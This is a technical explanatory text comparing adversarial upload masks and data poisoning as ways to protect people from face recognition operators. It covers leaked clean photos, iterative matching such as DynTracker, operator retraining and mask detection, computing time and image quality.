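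## What each approach assumes about the operator's photos

Upload masks and poisoning protect against different comparisons between a query photo and the operator's reference photos. Either side of the comparison can be clean or masked, which gives four combinations.

| | Clean query photo | Masked query photo |
|---|---|---|
| Clean reference photos | Neither approach helps | Upload masks can help |
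| Masked reference photos | Poisoning can help | Depends on whether the masks move the photos in different directions |

Suppose a user has 50 old clean photos online and has recently posted 10 masked ones. A street camera then photographs the user. If the operator holds the 50 old photos under the user's name, it compares a clean image with clean references. The 10 masked photos can't prevent a match, and no noise mask or poisoning scheme protects the user in this case.

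An upload mask instead applies when the operator tries to identify one of the 10 new photos. The mask has to move that photo's embedding far enough that some stranger's photo is nearer to it than any of the 50 old ones. The user doesn't have to change the old photos.

Poisoning is meant to keep the street camera image from being matched to the user, but it depends on the operator having masked reference photos. If the operator's only named photos of the user are the 10 masked ones, the camera image may match somebody else. If the operator also has the 50 old photos, 83% of its reference photos of the user are unmasked, and the camera image will probably match one of those.

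The operator could also store nine of the masked photos under the user's name and then try to identify the tenth. Even if the tenth is far from all 50 clean photos, it may be close to the other nine.

### What the user has to do

The table compares the two approaches in their basic forms.

| | Upload mask | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The user, before posting each photo | The user and anyone else who posts named photos of the user, before the operator collects them |
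| Photos to alter | Only those that need protection | Nearly all named photos of the user |
| What the user must know | One or more face models similar to the operator's | The same, and which clean photos are already public |
| What the operator may have | Clean, named photos of the user | Few or no clean, named photos of the user |
| Success | The masked photo doesn't lead to the user's name | Later clean photos don't lead to the user's name |

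A failed upload mask exposes one photo at first, whereas failed poisoning can expose the user in every later photo.

Cilloni and colleagues designed Ulixes to protect against an operator with unlimited computing power and a large collection of photos labeled with names, which may include photos of the user. They assume that the user has a consumer laptop, doesn't know what the collection contains and can't alter it. In their identification tests, the operator had 2, 5 or 15 clean photos of each person. Zhong and Deng also apply OPOM's masks only to query photos, because they assume that face recognition services may already have the originals.

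Shan and colleagues assume conditions more favourable to the user. In the basic version of Fawkes, the user masks every photo before sharing it, so the operator can collect only masked ones. The operator scrapes public photos but has no direct access to the user's private ones, so it cannot be the social network itself. It wants to recognise many people and makes no special effort to find this user.

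### When clean photos leak

A nearest-neighbour search explains why leaked photos matter so much to poisoning. Let q be the query photo, C the operator's clean references of the user and M the masked ones. The distance that decides whether the search finds the user is

min( smallest d(q, r) for r in C, smallest d(q, r) for r in M ).

Poisoning can increase only the distances to photos in M. In the earlier two-number example, poisoning made the system match the street camera image to a neighbour's photo, which was 0.5 away. The user's clean portrait, at (0.5, 0.7), is only 0.36 away. Once the operator adds it, the system identifies the user, however many masked photos the database also holds.

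In one test, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues left one of a user's photos clean and masked all the others. The clean photo greatly reduced protection, and they concluded that it was enough to break the existing poisoning schemes. Their main experiments had about 66 reference photos per person on average, so one clean photo would be less than 2% of them.

A classifier depends less on any single photo. Shan and colleagues trained one on a mixture of clean and masked photos, assuming the operator couldn't tell them apart by eye. Such a classifier may assign the user's name to two separate regions of the embedding space, or to one large region that covers both and the gap between them. It may also find features that the clean and masked photos share. Protection fell below 39% once more than 15% of the user's photos were clean.

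Posting more masked photos would lower the share of clean ones, but a user with 50 old clean photos would need about 283 masked ones to bring that share down to 15%, and would still be poorly protected.

As a remedy, Shan and colleagues propose the extra account described earlier, which they call a Sybil account. Its photos can show a friend or an artificial face, with noise that gives them embeddings close to those of the user's clean photos. The operator then has photos under two names in the same part of the embedding space. Its classifier has to draw a boundary between them, and a clean photo of the user may fall on the Sybil account's side.

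When the extra account had one photo for each clean original of the user's masked photos, protection stayed above 87% as long as less than 31% of the user's own photos were clean. Two photos for each original raised protection by another 5.5%. These results assume that the user and the operator have the same face model. When Shan and colleagues computed the noise on four models together and the operator used one of them, average protection stayed above 65% over the same range. They also report more than 80% protection when half of the photos are clean, but 83% of the example user's photos are clean.

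The remedy is also likely to work less well against a nearest-neighbour search, because a single clean reference photo can still be a closer match than all the decoys. By FoggySight's estimate of at least five decoys per clean photo, this user would need at least 250 decoys for fewer than half of searches to return a photo of the user as the nearest match.

Old photos remain useful to an operator for years. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite research showing that a model trained on photos of a person at 20 can reliably recognise them at 30. They also point out that an operator could use only photos posted before the first poisoning tools appeared. Even perfect poisoning would not protect anyone who already had named photos online by then from such an operator.

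Ulixes avoids this problem because its masks don't depend on the operator having few clean reference photos. But its tests used at most 15 clean reference photos per person, so they don't show how well a mask would work against 50.

### When both photos carry masks

A mask can move a photo far from the user's clean photos without moving it away from the user's other masked photos. Suppose a shared mask moves two photos' embeddings by the same amount s. The distance between the masked photos is then

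‖(f(x₁) + s) − (f(x₂) + s)‖ = ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖,

exactly what it was before. Real masks don't move every photo identically, but the cancellation can still be strong.

Separate masks can cause the same problem if their targets are similar. In the earlier example, an upload mask moved the holiday photo to (1.0, −0.3), 1.12 from the user's portrait and 0.50 from a stranger. The user's first poisoned profile picture was at (1.1, −0.2), only 0.14 from the masked holiday photo. An operator with that profile picture on file would identify the user in the holiday photo.

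Zhong and Deng tested masked photos against each other with OPOM, which makes one mask per person. They also made sets of 5 and 10 masks per person, designed to move photos away from the user's clean photos and from photos carrying the other masks. The table gives average top-1 protection for ordinary people across six target models, with the softmax surrogate. When a person had more than one mask, the masked reference and the query carried different ones.

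| Masks per person | Clean reference, masked query | Masked reference, masked query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.2% | 15.7% |
| 5 | 61.0% | 77.5% |
| 10 | 49.5% | 75.9% |

If a user applies the same mask to every photo, protection almost disappears once the operator has a named photo with that mask. Using several masks solves this problem, but each one protects less well against clean reference photos. The noise must now differ between masks as well as avoid the user's clean photos, and the directions that best avoid those photos may be similar for every mask.

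The results for 5 and 10 masks may also be too optimistic for the user in the example. If this user spread five masks evenly over the 10 new photos, each mask would be on two photos, so an operator holding nine of the photos would have a reference with the same mask as the tenth.

Making new noise for each photo doesn't guarantee that a face recognition model will fail to match a person's masked photos to one another. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DivTrackee versus DynTracker*, gave the operator one reference photo of each protected person, either clean or masked, and searched for that person's masked photos. On FaceScrub, PGD noise gave average protection across four face models of 86% with a clean reference and 61% with a masked one. For TIP-IM, average protection fell from 94% to 70%.

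On CelebA-HQ, the difference almost disappeared, with PGD noise protecting 72% of photos when the reference was clean and 74% when it was masked. The photos as well as the method evidently influence how similar the masks' effects are.

Fan and colleagues suggest that untargeted noise often pushes a person's photos towards the same nearby identity. This problem may be worse for makeup-based methods because they usually steer every photo towards one fixed face, as Ulixes did when it aimed masks at the farthest face. Cilloni and colleagues also tested Ulixes by training the identification methods on 15 clean and 15 masked photos of each person, and report that the masks still worked. However, they both computed and tested those masks on FaceNet, so the result may not hold for another model.

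### An operator that adds each match to its database

In most tests, the operator's database stays the same. Fan and colleagues instead propose DynTracker, which searches in rounds. After each round, it takes every photo it has attributed to the user and adds it to the database under the user's name, then searches the remaining photos again. It stops when a round produces no new matches.

The table shows how this works in the two-number example. The operator starts with the user's portrait at (0.5, 0.7) and a stranger's photo at (1.4, −0.6), and wants to identify three masked photos of the user, A, B and C.

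| Masked photo | Distance to portrait | Distance to stranger | Distance to A | Distance to B | Round in which the operator names the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.6, 0.0) | 0.71 | 1.00 | – | 0.41 | 1 |
| B (1.0, −0.1) | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.41 | – | 2 |
| C (1.1, −0.3) | 1.17 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 3 |

Only A is closer to the portrait than to the stranger, so B and C would be protected if the database were fixed. Once A is in the database, B can be identified because it is closer to A than to the stranger, and C can then be identified through B.

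A high protection rate for single photos can therefore be misleading. If the first search misses each photo with probability p, independently of the others, it misses all n photos with probability pⁿ. For 10 photos and a protection rate of 90%, that is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The operator would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one photo to start from.

The next table gives protection rates on FaceScrub against MagFace, a 2021 face recognition model. Clip2Protect is a makeup-based method, and DivTrackee is the method Fan and colleagues designed against DynTracker.

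| Protection | Clean reference, fixed database | Clean reference, DynTracker | Masked reference, fixed database | Masked reference, DynTracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 0.6% | – | – |
| PGD noise | 71.5% | 1.2% | 51.7% | 2.3% |
| TIP-IM | 86.2% | 2.9% | 59.4% | 3.5% |
| Clip2Protect | 66.2% | 2.0% | 19.6% | 2.0% |
| DivTrackee | 93.2% | 68.1% | 97.5% | 71.4% |

Fan and colleagues describe these figures as averages over five people. But they report identical figures for PGD, TIP-IM and Clip2Protect in a preliminary test that they say covered one person, so the averages may include fewer people than stated. The pattern was similar on three other face models and three other photo collections. On CelebA-HQ, where masked references had made little difference, DynTracker still reduced noise masks' protection to between 7% and 14%.

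The masks made people slightly easier to find with one model, MobileFace. DynTracker identified 89% to 91% of CelebA-HQ photos with noise masks when it started from a clean reference, compared with 86% of unmasked photos. The noise may have given each person's photos an extra feature in common.

DynTracker also defeats poisoning. In the preliminary test, the operator started with a masked reference and searched for clean photos. LowKey protected about 91% of the clean photos and Fawkes about 61% when the database was fixed, but each protected only about 1% against DynTracker. The first clean photo the operator recognises becomes a clean reference, and the other clean photos then match it. Poisoning can therefore fail without anyone leaking a named clean photo.

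A wrong match could lead to others in the same way, since a stranger's photo under the user's name might match more photos of that stranger. Fan and colleagues checked this for two people, each of whom had two false matches in the first round. Later rounds added a third false match for one person and none for the other.

That test may understate the problem for a face search service. Everyone else in the test had named photos in the database, so a stranger's photo would normally match the stranger's own references. The operator can't name many of the people on the web, so their photos have no such references to match.

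DivTrackee resists DynTracker by keeping the embeddings of the user's protected photos apart. It uses StyleGAN, an image generator, to redraw each photo with light make-up. This moves the new photo's embedding towards that of a randomly chosen face, and away from those of the clean photo and up to 10 protected photos it made earlier. Leaving out the random faces raised DynTracker's success rate by about 15 percentage points, and leaving out the comparison with earlier photos raised it by nearly 30. When both were left out, DynTracker found up to 95% of the photos.

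Even with both, DynTracker found about 30% of photos on FaceScrub and about half on CelebA-HQ. DivTrackee also changes photos much more than a noise mask does. Its average SSIM on FaceScrub is 0.38, where 1 means no change, compared with 0.81 for FaceCloak in the test described earlier.

The general idea may still help noise masks. For example, Protego's spreading term greatly reduced matches between masked photos. But nobody has shown in these tests that a faint noise mask with such a term can withstand an operator who keeps adding matches.

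### Photos and names from other people

Shan and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely control all the photos of themselves. Friends, employers, newspapers and government websites post them too, usually without masks. The harm from such a photo depends partly on whether it comes with a name.

If a friend posts a clean group photo and tags the user, the tag identifies the user without any face recognition and gives the operator a clean reference. That reference undermines poisoning and is one more photo that the user's masked uploads must not match. If the friend doesn't tag anyone, the photo is a clean query instead. Masking the user's own uploads can't protect it, but poisoning might if the operator has no clean references.

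The two approaches also differ in whether the user's own posts should name the user. A caption that names the user defeats an upload mask because the operator can read it. The caption also turns the masked photo into a named reference that may match later masked photos. Poisoning needs the name, since a masked photo can corrupt the operator's database only if the operator stores it under the user's name. A user who wants both protections would therefore need masks that keep the named photos from matching the unnamed ones.

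Shan and colleagues advise users to remove tags from friends' photos and to use privacy laws such as the right to be forgotten to get other photos taken down. Neither step removes copies that an operator has already made. Removing a tag may not hide the person's name, because others can sometimes work out who is in a photo from overlaps between people's friend lists.

A mask also gives little protection if somebody else posts the unmasked original of the same photo with the user's name. Cilloni and colleagues note that an operator could then match the two by simple visual comparison, because the background, clothes and pose are the same.

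Clean photos posted by friends could affect the operator's model as well as its database. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that many users will have both clean and masked photos online, because they forgot to mask some or other people posted unmasked ones. A model trained on both under the same name may learn to recognise people despite the noise, even if the operator has never heard of the masking tool.

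## What protection costs in computing time

Computing a mask takes time because the software must run a face model many times, and few people will wait long before posting a photo. Cilloni and colleagues consider five minutes per photo too long, since the photo itself probably took a few seconds to take. The total wait depends mainly on how many photos need a mask and whether each one needs a new search. Upload masks and poisoning use much the same search, so neither is inherently slower.

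### Counting passes

In each step of the search, the software runs the photo forward through the surrogate to get its embedding, then works backward through the network to get the gradient. Together, these two runs make one pass. The total time is roughly

T = N · S · K · V · t,

where N is the number of photos, S the number of steps, K the number of surrogate models and t the time for one pass. V is the number of versions of each photo that go through the model in every step. It is usually 1, but LowKey also uses a blurred copy, so its V is 2.

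| Method | Photos | Steps | Surrogates | Versions | Passes | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LowKey | 1 | 50 | 4 | 2 | 400 | For every photo |
| Fawkes, as first published | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | For every photo |
| OPOM | 10 | 16 | 1 | 1 | 160 | Once per person |
| FaceCloak | 8 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 80 | Once per person |

Ulixes has no fixed count because it stops when the embedding has moved far enough or hardly moves any more.

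The formula leaves out some smaller computations. LowKey also runs the network that measures visible change, and OPOM finds the nearest point of the convex hull for each photo in every step. With ten photos, that means choosing ten weights, which takes little computation compared with running a face model. Liu and colleagues list the same time, 2.81 seconds, for OPOM with the convex hull and for a simpler reusable mask without one, so the hull seems to add very little time. Once OPOM has made the mask, the software only has to find the face in each new photo and add the mask.

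Before its 80 passes, FaceCloak generates eight synthetic photos with Arc2Face, a diffusion model. That count excludes this step, which may take longer than the passes because diffusion models build each picture in many steps. Yahn and colleagues give no running time in seconds. Using 64 synthetic photos instead of eight would take 640 passes and add almost no protection.

### Why the measured times are hard to compare

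Ulixes takes 1.7 to 3 seconds per face on a low-end laptop with an Intel Core i5-8250U processor and no graphics card. The version without a target face, which scattered a person's photos best, takes 3 seconds. Cilloni and colleagues report that Ulixes is 20 times faster than Fawkes's fastest mode and 200 times faster than its standard mode. If they ran both programs on the same laptop, Fawkes would need up to a minute per photo in its fastest mode and up to ten minutes in its standard mode.

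Cherepanova and colleagues measured an average of 32 seconds per photo for LowKey and 54 seconds for Fawkes on an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. They processed every full-size reference photo of five people, one at a time. A graphics card can often work on several photos at once, so a large album might take less time per photo.

Ulixes looks about ten times faster than LowKey in these figures, and on weaker hardware, but its times are for one surrogate, FaceNet, while LowKey used four networks of 152 layers each. The Ulixes masks that reached 55% protection on Face++ combined three surrogates and would probably take about three times as long as a mask made with one. Combining the surrogates' gradients at every step, instead of combining finished masks, also requires holding all the models in memory at once, and a computer that runs out of memory can slow down sharply.

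LowKey's own time varies just as much between tests. Using a ResNet-50 surrogate on 100 images, Zhong and Deng measured 2.35 seconds per image, about one-fourteenth of the original figure. The formula explains most of the gap. The original test took 32 seconds for 400 passes, or 0.08 seconds per pass. If the later test kept the 50 steps and the blurred copy but used one surrogate, it needed 100 passes at about 0.024 seconds each. Most of the remaining difference is due to the size of the networks, since a 152-layer ResNet does roughly three times as much arithmetic as a 50-layer one. The full-size photos and the different graphics card could account for the rest.

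Zhong and Deng measured 10.88 seconds for LowKey without a graphics card. This is a better comparison with Ulixes's 3 seconds, since both tests used one surrogate and an ordinary processor, though the processors and face models still differed. Two other per-photo methods in the same test slowed from 1.65 to 6.69 seconds and from 3.50 to 41.20 seconds without the graphics card, so no fixed factor converts times measured with a graphics card into times without one.

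The amount of computation Fawkes needs also depends on how it is run. The released program's "mid" mode, which Cilloni and colleagues used to compare protection, runs at most 75 steps instead of 1,000. Cherepanova and colleagues used the highest setting.

### Generators, and the missing phone test

A trained generator makes a mask without searching for it, because the developer does the slow computation during training. Liu and colleagues found that AdvCloak takes 0.05 seconds to produce one reusable mask for a person, compared with 2.81 seconds for OPOM. AdvFaces, an older generator that makes a new mask for every photo, took 0.01 seconds per photo in their tests, so speed alone is a weak reason to reuse a mask if a generator is available. AdvFaces also protected more photos than AdvCloak.

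A newer generator, ARFP (asymmetric reversible face protection), ties each mask to a secret key so the user can remove it later. *Asymmetric Invertible Threat* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a time of about 0.05 seconds per photo, and its experiments ran on an Nvidia RTX 4060 graphics card. Average protection was 95.9% for ten people across eight face models. Most of the computing again goes into training, during which a second network repeatedly tries to restore the clean photo. The paper is inconsistent about ARFP's speed. Its results section describes optimisation methods such as Fawkes as much slower, but its discussion describes ARFP as slightly more demanding than Fawkes.

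None of these times was measured on a phone. Liu and colleagues call AdvCloak highly practical for users' own devices because its generator is small, and the ARFP paper makes a similar claim, but neither paper reports a test on such a device. In the survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, Zhang and colleagues class most face privacy filters as "client-side pre-upload", which describes where the user is supposed to apply the mask, not whether anyone has run the software on a phone. Still, a phone 50 times slower than the hardware in the ARFP test would finish a photo in 2.5 seconds, provided the generator fits in its memory.

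### Masking 200 photos

The table estimates the time needed to mask 200 photos, each showing one face. For methods that compute a new mask for every photo, the estimate is the published time multiplied by 200. For OPOM and AdvCloak, it includes the time to compute the mask once, but not the time to find the faces and add the mask.

| Method and test | Hardware | Time per mask | Total for 200 photos |
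|---|---|---|---|
| Ulixes, one surrogate | Laptop processor | 1.7–3 s | 6–10 minutes |
| LowKey, four surrogates, full-size photos | RTX 2080 Ti | 32 s | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| Fawkes, full-size photos | RTX 2080 Ti | 54 s | 3 hours |
| LowKey, ResNet-50 surrogate | Graphics card, model not stated | 2.35 s | 8 minutes |
| LowKey, ResNet-50 surrogate | Processor, model not stated | 10.88 s | 36 minutes |
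| AdvFaces | Not stated | 0.01 s | 2 seconds |
| ARFP | RTX 4060 | About 0.05 s | 10 seconds |
| OPOM | Not stated | 2.81 s | 2.81 seconds |
| AdvCloak | Not stated | 0.05 s | 0.05 seconds |

LowKey needs 80,000 passes for the whole album, and OPOM needs 160. This difference hardly matters for a few holiday photos, but it matters a great deal for video. A ten-minute clip at 30 frames per second has 18,000 frames, so LowKey would need almost 12 hours at 2.35 seconds per frame, while OPOM would still need only one mask.

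Upload masks and poisoning differ most in how many photos need a mask. A user who wants to post ten new photos and hide who is in them needs only ten upload masks, which take about five minutes at 32 seconds each. The other 190 photos can stay as they are. To poison the operator's references, the user has to mask nearly all 200 photos before the operator collects them, which takes 1 hour 47 minutes with the same program.

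Skipping photos to save time is also riskier with poisoning, because the photos left unaltered can undo it. But if the poisoning succeeds, the 1 hour 47 minutes of computing could be enough to protect any number of later photos.

Poisoning schemes can also differ in speed, as the LowKey and Fawkes times show. Poisoning can use a reusable mask, as when Chow and colleagues put Chameleon's masks on reference photos. Unlearnable examples take longer to make because the surrogate has to be trained during the search for the noise.

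### Sending photos to a server

A user without a fast computer can have a server compute the mask, but the server then receives the clean photo. If the company running the server keeps the photo, sells it or loses it in a data breach, a face recognition operator could end up with a clean reference photo of the user.

Reusable masks reduce the number of photos a user has to send to a server. Zhong and Deng count this as an advantage of OPOM, since the user sends one set of up to ten photos instead of every new one. FaceCloak needs only a single photo. But one clear portrait can be enough to recognise someone, so the gain is smaller than it seems. Whoever runs the server also has the mask and could subtract it from every photo the user posts later.

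Zhong and Deng describe an older method, APF (adversarial privacy-preserving filter), that splits the work between the user's device and a server but keeps the original photos on the device. AdvCloak does not need to upload anything to a server.

Computing power may not be a good reason to use a server. Ulixes runs on a laptop in seconds. In Zhong and Deng's test, the per-photo methods took 4 to 12 times as long without a graphics card. At the same ratios, OPOM's 2.81 seconds would become 11 to 33 seconds, which is a short wait for something the user does once. However, Yahn and colleagues call the search "prohibitively expensive" for a typical consumer device, and Liu and colleagues say OPOM inevitably requires an upload. A server makes more sense for FaceCloak because its image generator is probably harder to run at home.

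### The cost in image quality

The user also pays with a less attractive photo. One common measure is PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), which is

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / e),

where e is the typical change per colour value, calculated as the square root of the average squared change. A higher PSNR means less noise. In the ARFP paper's comparison, Fawkes in its highest mode has a PSNR of 22.4, Chameleon 28.5 and ARFP 31.2. These correspond to typical changes of about 19, 10 and 7 levels out of 255.

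However, the ARFP figure may describe the wrong photos, because Zhang, Yang and colleagues report exactly the same PSNR and SSIM (0.94) for photos from which the user has removed the mask with the correct key.

More computing time can make a photo look worse, as with LowKey's extra steps. Stopping after 20 steps instead of 50 would cut the number of passes by 60% and leave a cleaner photo, but it would weaken the protection. A fixed noise budget, as in OPOM, limits the damage to the photo.

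Cherepanova and colleagues suspect that it may be impossible to fool the best face recognition systems without visible changes. FaceCloak's results suggest that users can at least accept weaker protection in exchange for less visible noise. When Yahn and colleagues lowered the noise until the photos had an SSIM of 0.95, masks made on MobileNet still protected close to 70% of photos on five other models.

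### What the operator pays

An operator who replaces its face model has to compute new embeddings for its reference photos, which takes one forward run per photo. Each of LowKey's 400 passes in the mask search has a forward run and a backward run that takes about as much arithmetic, so the search equals roughly 800 forward runs. If the networks are similar in size, the user therefore needs about 800 times as much computing to mask a photo as the operator needs to re-embed it.

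Re-embedding a whole database can still take a lot of computing time. If a graphics card embeds 1,000 faces per second, a database of one million photos takes about 17 minutes. Clearview's 70 billion images would take one card more than two years, or 1,000 cards about 19 hours, if each image shows one face. The operator must also have kept the photos, because it can't compute a new embedding from the old one alone.

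Rotating the old embeddings to fit the new model would take far less computing time. But the masked photos would keep the misleading positions the old model gave them, so the rotation would not undo the poisoning.

Training a new model takes additional computing time. Cherepanova and colleagues trained each of their face models on more than five million photos for 120 rounds, or at least 600 million passes. Each pass also has to update the weights, so the training equals about 1.8 billion forward runs. Re-embedding a database the size of Clearview's would take almost 40 times as much computing as training such a model. A smaller operator can avoid training by downloading a pretrained model.

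To train a model on masked photos, an operator has to obtain or make some. Masking 50,000 training photos with LowKey would take 20 million passes, about 3% of the 600 million needed for training. An operator that upgrades its model to improve accuracy for everyone has to re-embed the whole database anyway, so the masked photos add almost no computing time.

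## What happens when the operator adapts or waits

A user has to choose a mask before posting a photo and can't change the copies an operator has already saved. The operator can respond later, by training a model to resist the mask or by keeping the photo until a better model appears. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that poisoning will fail because the operator can respond after the user has committed. Part of their argument also applies to upload masks.

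### A game in rounds

Most tests of poisoning have a single round. The user masks some photos, the operator trains or picks a model, and the user wins if the masks are faint and the model misidentifies clean photos of the user.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe a game with many rounds, in which the user posts newly masked photos each round and the operator adds them to the photos it has already collected. Both sides can change their methods between rounds, but only the operator can apply a new method to old photos.

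Suppose a user posts 20 photos with one masking tool in 2027 and 20 more with a better tool in 2029. If the operator then finds a model that resists the first tool but not the second, the operator can use the 20 older photos as references and ignore the newer ones. Those references will identify the user in later clean photos, however good the second tool is.

The masks have to mislead every model the operator uses over the years, because the operator can recognize the user with any one model that resists them, as long as the user's face hasn't changed too much. If each new model had an independent 20% chance of resisting the masks, the chance that they would still work after five new models would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

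Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore reject the idea of an arms race in which tools keep improving to counter better models. The user also has less information than the operator. The operator, like anyone else, can run Fawkes or LowKey, but the operator's model is private, so the user never learns whether the masks worked.

### Retraining on masked photos

To test an operator who adapts, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues picked one of the 530 celebrities in FaceScrub, masked all of that person's reference photos, and searched with the person's clean photos. They repeated this for 20 people and averaged the error rates (top-1 protection rates). With a model trained on CASIA-WebFace, the error rate was 8% without masks and 55% to 77% with Fawkes or LowKey.

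They then retrained the model on photos of 265 other celebrities. They ran the first version of Fawkes on the photos of all 265, LowKey on those of 150, and the updated Fawkes on those of 50. Because the clean and masked copies had the same name attached, training pushed the model to give them similar embeddings. The retraining took only 500 steps of 32 photos each. Afterwards, the error rate for people with masked references was no higher than for the average person.

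In the earlier two-number example, a masked profile picture at (1.1, −0.2) was 1.0 away from a street camera image of the user at (0.3, 0.4), while a neighbour's photo was only 0.5 away. If retraining moves the masked picture to (0.6, 0.6), it is 0.36 from the camera image, so the system identifies the user.

The retrained model also resisted masks on PubFig, a collection it had not been trained on. Retraining also worked for classifiers, even though the masks had caused an error rate of at least 93% when the operator trained only a final layer on top of a fixed embedding model.

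This task is easier than ordinary adversarial training because the operator has to resist only noise that already exists. In ordinary adversarial training, the attacker can compute new noise against the improved model. The test conditions may also have helped the operator, since the photos came from a curated collection and only one person at a time used masks. Other conditions favoured the user, since the test counted only the best match and all photos were already cropped and aligned, so the masks didn't have to survive unknown processing steps.

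### Detecting masked photos

An operator can also train a detector to find masked photos. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a small general-purpose image network on clean and masked photos of 25 people, then tested it on photos of 20 other people. For LowKey and the strongest setting of Fawkes, the detector found 99.8% of the masked photos (its recall), and 99.8% of the photos it flagged were masked (its precision). Even at Fawkes's weakest setting, it found 98.4% of the masked photos.

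A detector may miss masks made by a tool it wasn't trained on. A detector trained on Fawkes photos found 99.8% of LowKey photos, but one trained on LowKey photos found only 43.9% of Fawkes photos. Masks from a new tool might therefore go undetected until the operator obtains a copy of the tool.

The operator can use the detector to discard masked reference photos and keep any clean ones. If the detector raises a false alarm, the operator loses only one usable photo. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues warn of a more troubling use, in which police target people who try to hide.

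False alarms would matter much more in that case. The test had as many masked photos as clean ones, and judging by its figures, the detector wrongly flagged about 0.2% of the clean ones. If only one photo in 1,000 on the web has a mask, a million photos would include 1,000 masked ones, and the detector would flag 998 of them along with about 2,000 clean photos. About two-thirds of the people it singled out would therefore not have used a mask.

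Cilloni and colleagues argue that anomaly detection would fail against Ulixes because masked photos land among other people's embeddings. They note that no two embeddings were more than about 1.8 apart, far below FaceNet's maximum. This argument applies only to detectors that examine embeddings, and the detector described above examines pixels. It also conflicts with their explanation of why Ulixes works best without a target face, which is that the masks may move photos into parts of the embedding space where no real face lies.

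An operator who detects masks in uploaded photos knows which photos to clean up or try again with another model, although detection doesn't reveal who is in them.

### Waiting for a better model

An operator can also defeat a mask without knowing it exists. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested Fawkes and LowKey on seven face models, none trained on masked photos.

The first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, substantially raised the error rate only on its surrogate model, although Shan and colleagues had reported at least 95% protection no matter how the operator trained its model. The updated version, from April 2021, caused a 100% error rate on its new surrogate and worked on three other established models, but failed against MagFace and CLIP. LowKey worked against MagFace and failed only against CLIP.

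OpenAI trained CLIP to match images with captions, not to recognise faces. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that it still identified 83% of clean FaceScrub photos, and that LowKey masks raised its error rate only to 29%. Further training on faces increased its accuracy to above 95% but removed most of its resistance to masks. They therefore combined the weights of the two versions:

θ = 0.6 · θ_tuned + 0.4 · θ_CLIP.

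For example, a weight of 0.5 in the face-trained version and 0.3 in the original becomes 0.42. The combined model recognised 92% of clean photos. LowKey's masks doubled its error rate from 8% to 16%, but it still identified the user in 84% of searches.

The face tests are weak evidence about how protection changes over time. MagFace appeared a month before the updated Fawkes, and CLIP appeared in the same month as LowKey, so the masks failed on models that were unfamiliar but not newer. An operator who waits will have more unfamiliar models to choose from, so the argument still holds, but these tests don't show how quickly protection fades.

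Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested noise on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photos. They computed the noise with a budget of 16/255 on four image classifiers available in 2015, then tried it on later ones. The table gives the top-1 accuracy of some of these classifiers.

| Classifier | Year | Clean photos | Photos with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 2015 | 76% | 8% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 2016 | 79% | 15% |
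| Dual Path Network | 2017 | 80% | 25% |
| WSL-ResNeXt-101 | 2018 | 85% | 49% |
| SSL-ResNeXt-101 | 2019 | 82% | 26% |
| ResNeSt-101 | 2020 | 79% | 38% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-16) | 2020 | 83% | 57% |

The noise was generally less effective against newer models, although one classifier from 2019 did much worse on the noisy photos than one from 2018. The noise still lowered the vision transformer's accuracy by 26 percentage points, so Radiya-Dixit and colleagues overstate their case when they call it nearly ineffective against later models. But the correct answer was among the transformer's top five predictions for 86% of the noisy photos, and a face search service also returns a list of possible matches.

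Switching to a better tool doesn't repair the damage. On one model, the new version of Fawkes alone had caused a 100% error rate, but the rate was only 6% when half of a user's reference photos carried masks from the old version and half from the new one. The old masks barely changed how that model represented the photos, so those photos worked almost like unmasked references. A single unprotected photo weakens the protection by a similar amount.

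An operator might hesitate to adopt a more robust model if it is less accurate for everyone else. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues avoided most of this loss of accuracy by running MagFace first and using a robust model only when MagFace found no close match. They set the cutoff so that less than 2% of clean photos went through both models. The combined system resisted the masks and was at least as accurate on clean photos as MagFace alone, which was right 96.6% of the time.

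This approach works when masked references are far from everybody's clean photos, because a search for a masked user then finds no close match. Users could respond by cooperating. Alice could mask her photos so that their embeddings resemble Ben's, and a clean photo of Ben would then closely match Alice. The operator could then run a detector on Alice's photo and switch to the robust model if the detector found a mask. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe this exchange but report no experiment on it.

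### Does an upload mask avoid the problem?

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues limit their argument to poisoning. They say evasion favours the person adding the noise, because the operator "must commit to a defense" that the person can then adapt to. Cilloni and colleagues cite these findings as a reason to develop masks that don't depend on poisoning.

The remark holds for a check that happens only once. Suppose a website scans each photo as it arrives, acts on the result and deletes the photo. The website has already chosen its model, and the user can keep changing the mask until the photo gets through. Because the website then deletes the photo, it can't scan it again with a better model next year.

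A face search service that saves the photo can check it again with a newer model, so the timing problem returns. This conclusion comes from reasoning, not from an experiment. In the two-number example, one mask put the holiday photo at (1.0, −0.3), 0.50 from a stranger and 1.12 from the user's portrait. Suppose the operator adopts a model that leaves the clean photos in place but puts the masked one at (0.5, 0.2). The masked photo is now 0.5 from the portrait and 1.2 from the stranger, so the service identifies the user. To stay protected, the user would have needed a mask that misled every model the operator ever ran on that photo.

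The survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, by Zhang and colleagues, treats this as a problem for protective noise in general, since the user can't improve the noise after release. It finds that claims of protection fail most often against operators who know about the method, and it recommends testing masks against operators who switch models.

Retraining should also work against upload masks, because a model that gives clean and masked copies similar embeddings can match them whichever one is the reference.

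Upload masks keep one advantage over poisoning. If a new model defeats a user's old masks, the user can still protect the next photo with a mask computed on newer surrogates. That mask still has to keep the photo from matching clean references. With poisoning, the old photos become working references, so the operator can identify the user in later clean photos. The advantage of upload masks is smaller if the operator adds the newly identified masked photos to its database, because a new mask may resemble an old one.

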